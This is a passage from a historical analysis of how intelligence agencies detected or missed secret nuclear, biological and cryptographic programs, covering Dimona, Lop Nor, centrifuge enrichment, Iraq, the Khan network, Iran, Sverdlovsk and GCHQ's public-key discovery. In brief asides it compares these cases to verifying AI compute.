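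|---|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled graphite, for plutonium | 100 MW | mid-1961 | 30 kg |
| Heavy-water, for power and plutonium | 100 MW | mid-1962 to mid-1963 | 30 kg |
| Gas-cooled graphite, for power and plutonium | 200–300 MW | 1963 | 60–90 kg |
| Heavy-water, for research | 15 MW | mid-1962 | 4 kg |

Each atom of plutonium forms when uranium captures a neutron, and the supply of neutrons rises with the reactor's power. Every row therefore gives roughly 0.3 kilograms a year for each megawatt of heat. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, so the same buildings could have produced enough for less than one bomb a year or as many as fifteen.

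The analysts thought a 100-megawatt heavy-water reactor was most likely, partly because the power lines leading to the site looked too large for a research reactor. But their suspicion that Israel wanted weapons came from the secrecy and the remote location. The buildings were consistent with research, generating electricity or producing plutonium.

On 21 December Ben-Gurion told the Israeli parliament that the country was building a research reactor for industry, agriculture, health and science. JTA's *Ben Gurion Reports on New Atomic Reactor Stresses Peaceful Purposes* reports its announced power as 24,000 kilowatts, or 24 megawatts. At the rate in the table, even a reactor of that size would produce about 7 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for roughly one bomb. A peaceful reactor of the declared size could have looked exactly like a small weapons reactor.

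The joint estimate was right about Dimona's purpose but put plutonium production too early. It projected that Israel would have some weapons-grade plutonium in 1963 or 1964, and possibly in 1962. Production began around 1966, according to Cohen and Burr (2025) in *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*. American analysts had earlier predicted the Soviet bomb several years too late.

### The post-mortem of January 1961

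On 13 December 1960 the board that oversaw American intelligence asked why nobody had recognised the Dimona project sooner. The Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee answered in its *Postmortem* (1961), which attributed the delay more to poor communication and analysis than to a lack of evidence. Parts of the intelligence community had held useful information since April 1958, and the committee thought that interpreting it properly could have exposed the project at least a year earlier.

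The April 1958 information came from Ernst David Bergmann, the chairman of Israel's atomic energy commission. After a report in the *Jerusalem Post*, the State Department had asked its embassy to find out about French-Israeli cooperation. Bergmann told an embassy officer that the French link was only an exchange of information, but he also mentioned plans for an "experimental" reactor within two or two and a half years. The Americans assumed he meant the small reactor at Soreq and accepted his account of the French link. The State Department then filed the report under research and development, where anyone looking for nuclear intelligence was unlikely to find it.

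In June 1959 Norwegian officials told a visitor from the Atomic Energy Commission that they were selling heavy water to Israel. The embassy in Oslo sent a memorandum to Washington, where it stayed at the middle levels of the State Department and the Commission until December 1960. The sale was potentially the best clue of all, because Soreq ran on ordinary water and Israel had announced no reactor that needed a large quantity of heavy water. But the Norwegians had not mentioned that the order was for 20 tons, and nobody asked about the quantity.

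A third report, from secret sources in mid-1959, was about the Negev site itself. According to the National Security Archive, analysts discounted it because other information in the report was demonstrably false.

Each of these reports had an innocent explanation on its own. An experimental reactor could have been Soreq, a country can buy heavy water for research, and a source who is wrong about one thing may be wrong about the next. Together they pointed to a heavy-water reactor that Israel had not announced, and the failure to compare them was administrative. But the committee already knew the answer when it picked the three or four relevant reports out of everything that came in during 1958 and 1959. An analyst at the time would also have had to reject all the false leads.

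John Hadden, who ran the CIA's Tel Aviv station in the 1960s, believed that officials sympathetic to Israel had deliberately held reports back. Brugioni's story about Eisenhower also suggests intent. No documents support either account, but the committee was examining its own colleagues and had little reason to look for motives.

Cohen and Burr argue that if the United States had found Dimona a year or two earlier, pressure on France and Norway might have ended the project.

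### The plant under the ground

A country with a reactor still needs a reprocessing plant to extract plutonium for a bomb from the used fuel. Anyone who knew that Dimona included one would have known what the reactor was for. The French-Israeli agreement included a reprocessing plant, and the builders put it underground, on six levels. Once they had covered it, aerial photographs could show at most the ground above it.

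On 2 December 1960 the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee correctly reported that the Dimona project included a plutonium separation plant, but it did not explain how it knew. *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) calls this the only known American report of the period to say so without qualification. When Eisenhower met his advisers on 19 December, his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, doubted that there was such a plant. John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, replied that his people believed there was, and that it would make no sense for the Israelis to do only part of the job. But for most of the 1960s American estimates assumed that Israel had not yet decided whether to build one. Burr and Cohen cannot explain the change, except to suggest that very few people had seen the evidence.

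Visits to the site made the mistake worse. American scientists inspected Dimona eight times between 1961 and 1969. The Israelis spent weeks preparing for each team, hiding the underground plant and disguising other equipment so that the reactor would pass for a research centre. In September 1962 they also gave a surprise tour of about 40 minutes to two Americans on their way back from the Dead Sea. The two left with the impression that it was a research reactor, according to the Wilson Center, but the CIA and the State Department wondered whether the invitation had been a trick.

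The team that visited in January 1965 found no weapons work and thought that Israel could install a separation plant within 12 to 18 months. Israel had completed one by the end of that year. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, the visitors saw a disorganised site with low morale, although American officials had other grounds for suspicion, including Israel's secret purchase of 80 to 100 tons of uranium concentrate from Argentina. In 1966 the inspectors saw a "bare possibility" that the reactor had made about 3 kilograms of plutonium since the previous visit. They recommended constant surveillance of the whole country in case it had a reprocessing plant elsewhere.

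How much a clean inspection proves depends on how likely the inspectors were to find a weapons program if there was one. The same was true of the empty charcoal filters over Germany in 1944. The teams looked for indirect signs, such as radioactive waste and how often the operators changed the fuel, but their hosts controlled what they saw of both. Measuring krypton-85 from a distance would hardly have helped, because the trace from a few kilograms of Israeli plutonium would have been smaller than the measurement error.

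In February 1967, several Israeli sources who knew about the separation plant at Dimona finally contradicted the inspectors. They told the American embassy that the plant was finished or nearly so, that the reactor was running at full capacity, and that Israel could have a bomb in six to eight weeks. The State Department's intelligence bureau could neither confirm nor dismiss this, and asked the next inspectors to look into it. In April those inspectors reported categorically that no such plant existed or was under construction. About a month later, as war approached, Israel assembled its first two or three nuclear devices.

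Other governments had similar trouble. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* finds that in 1974 West German intelligence could say only that Israel would have had enough plutonium for four or five bombs after 1970, and that in 1985 West German intelligence still had no proof of a finished weapon. In the United States, the question of the separation plant stayed open until the late 1960s. In 1969, President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir privately agreed that the United States would tolerate an Israeli bomb as long as Israel kept it secret.

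### What photographs got right and wrong in China

In China, American analysts could not visit the sites or question a friendly contractor, so they depended much more on imagery. At Lop Nor, in the western desert, photographs from April 1964 showed a tower about 100 metres high. By August there were bunkers, instrument positions and part of a wide circle scraped into the ground around the tower. An American estimate of 26 August identified the place as a nuclear test site that could be ready in about two months. China exploded its first bomb there on 16 October.

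A tower inside a ring of instruments has few uses other than a nuclear test, and its builders must finish it before the test, so in this case a series of photographs showed both the site's purpose and roughly when the test would happen. Yet in the same estimate, analysts judged that the explosion would probably come after 1964, because they did not think China had enough material for a bomb.

The Americans had reached this view from photographs of factories. They mistook a nuclear fuel plant at Baotou for China's plutonium reactor and calculated that it had started too recently to have produced enough plutonium. They correctly identified the huge building at Lanzhou as a gaseous diffusion plant, but thought it was too small to enrich uranium to weapons grade without a second building, which they expected to take years. But the output depended on the machinery inside, and Lanzhou had been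 producing weapons-grade uranium since January. The Americans learned this after the test, when they found uranium-235 in the debris instead of the plutonium they had expected.

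## Procurement trails and the shrinking footprint of uranium enrichment, 1970–2009

A gaseous diffusion plant like the one at Lanzhou is hard to hide from satellites. Gas centrifuges, which spread from the 1970s on, use a small fraction of the power and can be housed in buildings that look like ordinary workshops. Governments searching for secret enrichment plants therefore began to monitor countries' purchases as well as their construction.

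### Why a centrifuge plant is hard to see

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and a bomb typically needs about 90%. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and about 1% heavier. Enrichment plants turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and separate the two isotopes by weight. Gaseous diffusion forces the gas through a porous barrier, which the lighter molecules pass through slightly more easily. A centrifuge spins the gas so fast that the heavier molecules concentrate near the wall.

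Neither method enriches uranium much in one pass. The separation factor is the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the enriched stream, divided by the same ratio in the depleted stream. Wood, Glaser and Kemp, writing in Physics Today (2008), put it at no more than 1.004 for diffusion and typically 1.2 to 1.5 for centrifuges. Enriching uranium from 0.7% to 90% uranium-235 multiplies the isotope ratio by about 1,250, which ideally takes about 1,800 stages at a factor of 1.004 but fewer than 30 at 1.3. Real plants need more. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995) gives about 3,000 stages for a diffusion plant making weapons uranium, and Wood, Glaser and Kemp give 30 to 40 for early centrifuges.

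Compressors must repressurize the gas at every stage of a diffusion plant, and the energy they use ends up as heat. A centrifuge rotor spins in a vacuum with little friction, so it needs little power once it is up to speed. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units, which reflect both the amount of uranium and how far the plant enriches it. The usual figures are 2,400 to 2,500 kilowatt-hours per unit for diffusion and about 50 for modern centrifuges.

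The diffusion figure is about right. Physics Today reported in 1973 that the American diffusion plants needed 6,000 megawatts, enough for all of Minnesota, to produce 17.2 million units a year. That is about 3,050 kilowatt-hours a unit, for plants built mostly in the 1940s and 1950s. The Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* says only that centrifuges might use as little as a tenth of the power. But Wood and his co-authors compare 10,000 watts per square metre for a diffusion plant with about 160 for a typical centrifuge plant, which supports the larger gap.

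A plant that produces 5,000 units of enrichment work a year can supply roughly one bomb annually, since Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols Produced by UF6 Released*, puts the work for a single weapon at 3,500 to 7,000 units. The plant would need about 12 million kilowatt-hours a year if it used diffusion, a steady load of 1.4 megawatts. Centrifuges would reduce that to 250,000 kilowatt-hours, a steady load of just under 30 kilowatts, or about as much as two dozen American homes use.

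Satellites might well miss even a 1.4-megawatt load. But nobody could build a diffusion plant that small and efficient, because it would still need about 3,000 stages, each with its own compressors. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes R. Scott Kemp, who writes that the wartime plant at Oak Ridge covered 44 acres under one roof and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By contrast, he writes, a centrifuge plant could make one bomb's worth a year in a space the size of a high-school cafeteria, running on a single diesel generator.

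When a process becomes more efficient, its signature can fall below the detection threshold even if nobody tries to hide it. If each unit of output produces a signature s, and a method detects only signatures larger than T, the smallest output it can find is

Q = T / s

Suppose a method could find any enrichment plant that draws more than 1 megawatt. It would detect a diffusion plant once the plant produced about 3,600 units a year, less than one bomb's worth. A centrifuge plant could produce about 175,000 units a year, enough for 35 bombs, before it reached the same threshold. (An AI cluster can shrink out of sight in the same way as algorithms improve.)

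The centrifuges also improved. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* reports that the European company Urenco started with models that produced 1 unit a year or less and by 2004 had models that produced nearly 100. At those rates, 50 new machines could do the work of 5,000 old ones, though the new ones are harder to make.

Other traces are just as faint. Most of the pipes in a centrifuge plant run below atmospheric pressure, so very little gas leaks out. Wood and his co-authors conclude that nobody could detect the leaks more than a few kilometres away, which makes them useless for finding a plant whose location is unknown. The Office of Technology Assessment also lists the electrical disturbance that the rotors' power supply sends back into the grid and the machines' distinctive noise as possible signs, but an observer would probably have to be close by to use either.

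### Iraq's electromagnetic program

Iraq's program shows that even a process with a large signature can escape notice if analysts do not expect anyone to use it. Iraqi officials later said they decided to enrich uranium secretly after Israel bombed their Osirak reactor in 1981, according to a 1992 article in Physics Today. Iraq put most of its effort into electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Its machines, called calutrons, send charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, where the lighter ones follow a tighter curve. The United States abandoned the method because it used so much electricity, but Iraq chose it because it was relatively simple and export controls did not stop Iraq from buying material for the magnets, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Uranium Production* explains.

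Intelligence agencies had assumed that satellites and electronic surveillance would reveal a project as large as Iraq's, which used so much power, at an early stage. They also thought that no country would bother with technology from the Second World War, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. Satellites had photographed the main plant at Tarmiya, and American aircraft bombed it during the 1991 Gulf War, but analysts did not know that it was built to enrich uranium. They also missed a smaller centrifuge effort. The Pentagon admitted that it had not bombed the site at Furat because it had mistaken the site for a general industrial facility, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported.

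*EMIS Procurement*, a case study of how Iraq bought equipment for its calutrons, credits careful buying with keeping the program secret until after the war. Timing may have helped too, because a finished plant at full power would have been more conspicuous. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* says that only eight large separators were in limited operation at Tarmiya when the war began. By Iraq's own account, its two sites had produced about 1.3 kilograms of uranium, enriched to an average of 7.2% at one and 3% at the other.

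### What inspectors learned from swipes

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) arrived in Iraq within six weeks of the agreement that ended the war. By then the Iraqis had removed much of the most incriminating equipment and prepared cover stories for the rest. So the inspectors took samples of dust, soil, plants and water as well as looking for machines. The first eight inspections in 1991 produced 464 samples, including some of building materials.

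To take a swipe sample, an inspector wipes a surface with very clean cloth or paper and seals the swipe in a bag. A laboratory can then analyse the whole swipe or pick out single particles under a microscope. Analysing single particles costs more but is more sensitive, because a grain of highly enriched uranium would hardly change the average of a sample full of ordinary dust. Particles survive washing. People and air currents also carry them into corridors and neighbouring rooms, so the inspector does not have to reach the enrichment machines.

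The laboratories found that uranium from Iraq had a mix of isotopes that matched nothing the country had declared. Some of it contained far less uranium-235 than the waste from commercial enrichment plants, which typically contains about 0.3%. Only electromagnetic or laser separation could have produced uranium that depleted. Nobody thought Iraq was ahead of Western laboratories in laser enrichment, but the experts took a while to accept that it had used calutrons, which separate isotopes electromagnetically. Meanwhile, a defector had described the program to American officials. After three inspections, the combined evidence forced Iraq to admit to the program.

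The IAEA believed that routine swipes in the 1980s would easily have revealed the work, since some of it took place at Tuwaitha, a complex that inspectors already visited. The Office of Technology Assessment was less sure, because if Iraq had expected swipes, it might have put the work elsewhere, at greater cost and with other risks of discovery.

Swipes can also be contaminated. A scientist from an American national laboratory apparently carried particles from his workplace to several sites in Iraq, where colleagues unknowingly collected them. More basically, inspectors have to choose a building and get inside it before they can take swipes. On-site checks of AI data centers would have the same limitation.

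### The Khan network and the BBC China

A centrifuge plant needs little electricity but many precisely made parts, and a country that cannot make them must buy them. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for Urenco in the Netherlands in the 1970s, copied centrifuge blueprints and took them home. He used his European contacts to build the plant that enriched the uranium for Pakistan's first bomb. Later he sold old parts and designs on the black market. Iran and Libya bought them, while Iraq declined because it feared a sting operation, according to Wood, Glaser and Kemp.

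Libya ordered a complete plant with 10,000 centrifuges. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* estimates that Khan had to buy or make about a million parts to supply it, or about 100 for each machine. In principle, each part was a chance for somebody to notice an unusual order. Khan's network reduced the risk by dividing the work. Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia* quotes the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, on how a component designed in one country could pass through three others before it reached the buyer in a fifth. The network favoured places with weak export controls, including Dubai, Malaysia and South Africa, and used false documents to hide who would receive the goods.

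A source inside the supply chain exposed the shipments to Libya. The CIA penetrated a Malaysian company that was making the centrifuge parts, according to the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*. A press account reposted by OODA Loop adds that satellites followed one consignment to Dubai, where the network relabelled it "used machinery" and loaded it onto a German-owned ship, the BBC China. In October 2003, after the ship had passed through the Suez Canal, the owner diverted it to Taranto, in southern Italy, at the request of the German authorities. Investigators found several thousand centrifuge components on board. The Mail & Guardian's *Uranium kit seizure pushed Libya to come clean* (2004) reported that the cargo was not on the ship's manifest, so a customs check of the papers alone would not have revealed it.

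The seized shipment was the fourth from the Malaysian factory, and Business Recorder reported that American and British intelligence failed to detect another that arrived the following March. But the seizure led investigators to other parts of the network. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* connects it to a raid in Johannesburg, where police found a massive system built to operate 1,000 centrifuges.

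In December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs. It had already been in secret talks for six months when the ship was seized, and Dawn reported that American officials disagreed about how much the seizure had influenced Libya's decision.

### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. CIA analysts concluded that the tubes were for centrifuge rotors. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy disagreed, because the tubes were too narrow and thick-walled to be a sensible choice for rotors. The tubes also had the same 81-millimetre diameter as an artillery rocket that Iraq already produced.

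Analysts who suspected centrifuges cited the secrecy of the purchase, the high price and the exact specifications, which seemed excessive for a simple rocket. But United Nations sanctions prohibited Iraq from importing arms, so it had a reason to hide the purchase either way. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate adopted the majority view that the tubes were for centrifuges, with dissents from the Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau. IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq that autumn, and in early 2003 they reported that the evidence pointed to rockets. After the American-led invasion, investigators found that Iraq had not restarted its centrifuge program and had wanted the tubes for rockets.

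Iraq would have hidden the order whether it was building centrifuges or rockets, so the secrecy was almost no evidence for one over the other. Analysts could distinguish between the two by the dimensions, which fitted the rocket better.

Before 2002, most officials and experts also believed that Iraq probably had research programs and remained interested in nuclear weapons, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The agencies had missed the calutrons and had good reason to fear missing something again, which probably made them more willing to accept weak evidence. In December 2008 President George W. Bush called the intelligence failure over Iraqi weapons the biggest regret of his presidency, according to the NTI chronology.

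### Natanz and Fordow

Iran had been working on centrifuges in secret for more than 15 years when an exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, publicly named a site near Natanz in August 2002. Independent analysts then found the site in commercial satellite images, which showed large underground halls under construction. The images helped confirm the report, but few people would have known where to look without it. In February 2003 Iran confirmed that it was building two centrifuge plants. It said they were for reactor fuel, but the same buildings could have been used to enrich uranium for weapons.

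IAEA inspectors learned more from swipe samples. Iran delayed sampling at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, and renovated the premises beforehand, but the swipes still picked up enriched uranium. In late 2003 Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with small amounts of uranium hexafluoride between 1999 and 2002, which it should have declared.

Inspectors also found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran. This looked like evidence of work on a bomb, but Iran said the particles had arrived on imported equipment, and later tests on Pakistani components largely supported this. A swipe can therefore show that a surface has been in contact with highly enriched uranium without showing who produced it or where. Similarly, there were reports in 2008 of highly enriched uranium on North Korean documents, but nobody had found an enrichment plant in the country.

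Iran's second plant, inside a mountain at Fordow near Qom, was harder to see. Iran told the IAEA about it on 21 September 2009. Four days later the American, British and French leaders announced that their governments had known of the site for some time. Officials said they had spent years putting together several kinds of intelligence. Satellites could photograph the tunnelling, but armies dig tunnels for many reasons, so the pictures alone could not show that the mountain contained an enrichment plant.

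The plant's small size was evidence of its purpose. Iran had designed it for about 3,000 centrifuges, which at roughly one separative work unit each would produce about 3,000 units a year. A large power reactor needs more than 100,000. President Obama argued that the plant's size and configuration did not fit a peaceful program. Iran replied that it had built the plant as a protected reserve in case Natanz was bombed, which could also explain its small size.

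### Kemp's argument and the replies to it

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and former State Department adviser, thinks technology controls can no longer prevent secret centrifuge programs. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014), he argues that nearly every state can now build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or materials that exporters can control. He also considers a secret plant enormously difficult to detect. If he is right on both points, neither export controls nor remote sensing can stop a determined government, and other countries have to address its reasons for wanting a bomb.

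The evidence for the first claim is largely historical. Kemp and his colleagues studied 21 centrifuge programs and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier had slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing caught up with what centrifuges required.

Kemp's own attempts to find a way around the second claim give it some support. In his 2008 paper he proposed looking for the conversion plant that makes the uranium hexafluoride instead of the centrifuges. A conversion plant runs its gas above atmospheric pressure, so it leaks more than the centrifuges do. In damp air the gas turns into particles of uranyl fluoride, which do not occur in nature. Kemp modelled a plant that supplied enough gas for one bomb a year and leaked about 10 grams a day. In his model, the particles made up about one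 part in a billion of the dust in city air 200 to 300 kilometres away.

Some laboratory methods can measure such small concentrations, but Kemp could not name one that would certainly work for uranyl fluoride in mixed dust. He also took his leak rate from a single American plant of the 1960s and assumed that no other conversion plant was nearby. Two years later, *Source Terms for Routine UF6 Emissions* (Kemp, 2010) noted that nobody had published a measured rate for routine leaks from either kind of plant. A modern plant that leaks less might be much harder to detect than the one in his model.

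In 2018 Kemp still hoped for a sensor cheap enough to place all over a country. He described to MIT News' *Explained* a sealed, solar-powered box with a small fan, which would report any uranyl fluoride it detected. Analysts could then use weather data to trace the particles back to a few buildings and ask for an inspection. But the detector did not yet exist, and the country would have to allow the boxes. Kemp's 2016 review, *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, concluded that countermeasures would probably force long-term verification to rely on other methods.

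One reply is that a state can possess the technology without being able to use it. Kemp partly accepts this, since he thinks weak institutions held back Libya and possibly Iraq. Libya had money, designs and boxes of parts, but still had no working plant when it gave up. Export controls can add to the difficulties in such countries, even if they would hardly slow a more capable state.

In 2008, Wood, Glaser and Kemp also saw some value in controlling materials. If inspectors tracked uranium hexafluoride from the plant where it is made, a government would find it harder to divert any to secret centrifuges. It would then need a secret conversion plant as well, which would give investigators another facility to look for, though the centrifuges themselves would be no easier to find.

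Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, largely sympathized with Kemp's case. But in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, he pointed out that American experts had argued since 1945 over whether to restrict the supply of technology or reduce the demand for weapons, and he doubted that one article would settle the debate.

The cases of Libya and Iran suggest that secret centrifuge programs can be discovered even when remote sensors cannot detect them. Kemp says the best information on Iran came from traditional intelligence rather than inspections. Producing bomb material takes many people a long time, and any of them may talk, although this is less likely in a closed society such as North Korea. Libya and Iran had also bought from Khan, which made them vulnerable to informants among his suppliers. A state that makes its own parts leaves a much thinner procurement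 trail. Braun and Chyba warned that trade in nuclear technology among developing countries could also weaken controls on suppliers, because more countries could do without the traditional exporters.

Known cases cannot show how often intelligence succeeds, because they exclude programs that stayed secret. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall that it said held 2,000 centrifuges. The hall was at Yongbyon, the country's best-known nuclear site, which satellites had photographed for decades.

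## Secret programs with little to photograph: biological weapons and cryptography, 1969–1997

A centrifuge hall is hard to find, but an inspector who gets inside can usually tell what it is for. A biological weapons factory can pass for a vaccine plant even from the inside. In cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers, the secret may be a piece of mathematics that needs no factory.

### A weapons program inside a civilian industry

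In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program. In April 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of such weapons. Britain's draft had provided for on-site verification, but American and Soviet negotiators took it out. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its program at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed.

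According to Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, the program grew to between 40 and 50 sites with about 65,000 staff. Just under 40 of the sites belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation the government created in 1973 and presented as civilian. Many of these sites also made medicines and veterinary products for sale. Smithson, who has visited 16 of the Soviet facilities, writes that bioweapons plants have "scant exterior visual signatures". Drug companies, dairies and breweries use similar equipment, so even a clear photograph of a plant would have fitted many innocent explanations.

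The Soviet Union also supplied the program mainly from its own industry, which avoided much of the risk that Libya and Iraq took by buying parts abroad. Few people at the institutes knew the full scope of the work, even in their own building. Most recruits accepted what looked like ordinary research jobs. Those given a second level of clearance learned that the work had a military use, but their superiors described it as defence against an American program. Only those cleared to the third level learned that it was offensive.

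The Soviet Union had the same difficulty judging the American program. After November 1969, a double agent working for the United States told the Soviets, falsely, that the Americans were secretly continuing their program. Soviet intelligence never found such a program, but the United States had so many laboratories that a failed search was weak evidence that none existed. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists review of the standard history, repeats that history's suggestion that the false reports may have reinforced what the Soviets already believed. Leitenberg, who co-wrote the history, later concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the reports had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty.

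### Rumours from Sverdlovsk

In October 1979 a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt reported, without details, that a germ accident in the Soviet Union had killed thousands. Early in 1980 it added that in April 1979 an explosion had released anthrax from a military installation near Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Anthrax is a bacterial disease that mainly affects grazing animals, but it can kill people who inhale its spores.

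American analysts went back to satellite photographs and intercepted signals from the spring of 1979. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and evidence that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city (Wampler and Blanton, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, 2001). The satellites had recorded possible signs of the accident months earlier, but nobody had known to look for them.

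The roadblocks were also weaker evidence of an accident than they seemed. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and during the outbreak they stopped vehicles at highway checkpoints and burned uninspected meat. Fire brigades washed trees and the outsides of buildings. Some of what a satellite could see would therefore have looked the same whether the cause was contaminated meat or an accident, although activity around Compound 19 itself fitted an accident there better.

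In March 1980 the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* blamed the outbreak on an accident at the military facility. It argued that the facility must have held more of the agent than peaceful work required, and saw a "high probability" that a weapons program was still active there. In a partial dissent, the State Department agreed that the accident pointed to weapons stocks but did not think there was enough evidence of current production.

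The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to review the evidence. He was sceptical because much of the evidence came second-hand from Soviet doctors, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Meselson also had reason to distrust the agencies' judgement, since he helped discredit their claim that Soviet allies were using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia.

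In 1988 Soviet physicians came to the United States and presented 96 cases, of which they classed 79 as intestinal and 17 as skin infections. Meselson found their account plausible, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. American intelligence still called it a fabrication. Neither side could settle the matter because the Soviet government did not let independent investigators into the city.

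### Pasechnik and Alibek

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Soviet institute, defected to Britain. He described a network of secret laboratories hidden behind Biopreparat, a commercial front (Wright 2001, *Vladimir Pasechnik*). Western governments finally had a senior witness from inside the program, seventeen years after the treaty.

The Soviet leadership nevertheless continued to deny the program. Britain and the United States protested in March 1990, and their leaders and diplomats raised the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev told them there was no such program, although Politburo documents show he knew about it. Hoffman (2010) published internal records in which the leadership debated how to maintain the cover-up. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation to President George H. W. Bush in February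 1992.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, defected to the United States the same year. His account showed that even the Reagan administration's accusations had understated the program. It also illustrates why governments need to check defectors' claims. The CIA and the Pentagon concluded that Alibek had exaggerated annual Soviet production, but American visitors to the plants later found enormous capacity. He may have described that capacity accurately but overstated the actual output.

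Biopreparat's staff also knew only part of the program. Zilinskas notes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016) that even its managers lacked the clearance to learn about decisions at the top, and the official records remain classified. The defence ministry's own part of the program is much less well known. Russia agreed in September 1992 to give outsiders access to the ministry's biological facilities, but the negotiations collapsed, and in 2014 Leitenberg reported that three main laboratories were still closed.

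The Kyiv Independent's *Satellite images show expansion at Soviet-era bioweapons lab in Russia* reports that satellites have photographed ten buildings put up after early 2022 at Sergiyev Posad-6, a former weapons centre near Moscow. Analysts knew where to look because they already knew the site's history. But treaty members may do defensive research, and photographs of a laboratory's exterior cannot show whether the work inside is defensive or offensive.

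### How fieldwork settled the cause

Russia finally let Meselson and a team of specialists visit Sverdlovsk in June 1992 and again in August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records, so the team reconstructed the outbreak from a government list of 68 dead, gravestones, autopsy notes, hospital lists and interviews with families. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) presents the data they assembled on 66 people who died and 11 who survived.

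The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77 people, and plotted where each had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April 1979. Of these, 57 fell in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more worked elsewhere but lived in the strip. Farther south, sheep or cattle had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, one of them 50 kilometres from the compound.

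The team then looked for the date of the release. Five victims lived and worked outside the affected area but had attended classes for military reservists at an army base next to Compound 19. The classes began on Monday, 2 April, and the first known patient fell ill on 4 April. From 2 to 4 April, according to the city's airport records, the wind blew along the line of victims only on 2 April. In the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of readings showed a wind from that direction.

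Contaminated meat might have made people ill near a particular farm or market, but it would not explain why the victims lined up with the wind direction on a single day. Autopsy slides also showed the damage that inhaled anthrax causes. "This is definitive proof," Meselson said when the paper appeared, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*.

The intelligence agencies were right about the cause but wrong about some of the evidence they cited for it. A CIA memorandum from about 1980 gave weight to reports that soldiers had handled the outbreak almost alone, but Meselson and colleagues found that military personnel took little or no part in the public health measures. Because people kept dying for weeks, the analysts had also assumed that some victims ate infected meat. Studies from the 1950s, which researchers had since overlooked, showed that inhaled spores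 can take weeks to cause illness, so a single release could explain all the deaths. The early press estimate of a thousand or more dead was also far too high.

The size of the release remained in dispute. Meselson estimated it at between a few milligrams and a gram, while American intelligence had suggested as much as 10 kilograms. The difference mattered because a very small release could have come from defensive research, which the treaty allowed. The map and wind records could show where the spores came from, but evidence of their purpose came mainly from people who had worked in the Soviet program.

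### The idea that Britain kept secret

James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. They secretly developed a way for two people to communicate securely without first sharing a secret key.

In an ordinary cipher, the sender and the receiver use the same key, so somebody has to deliver it safely beforehand. This becomes expensive when thousands of people need to communicate. Ellis began to doubt that the delivery was necessary after he read about a wartime idea from Bell Telephone Laboratories. In that scheme, described in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998), the receiver of a telephone call would add noise to the line, and an eavesdropper would hear only noise. The receiver could subtract the noise because he knew exactly what he had added, so the speaker would not need a key.

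By January 1970 Ellis had written an internal report arguing that the same thing was possible with digital messages. He called it "non-secret encryption", but had no practical method. Cocks supplied one in a report dated 20 November 1973, and Williamson followed in 1974 with a way for two people to agree on a secret number over an open line.

Cocks's method was a variant of the one now known as RSA. It relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. A small example shows how RSA works:

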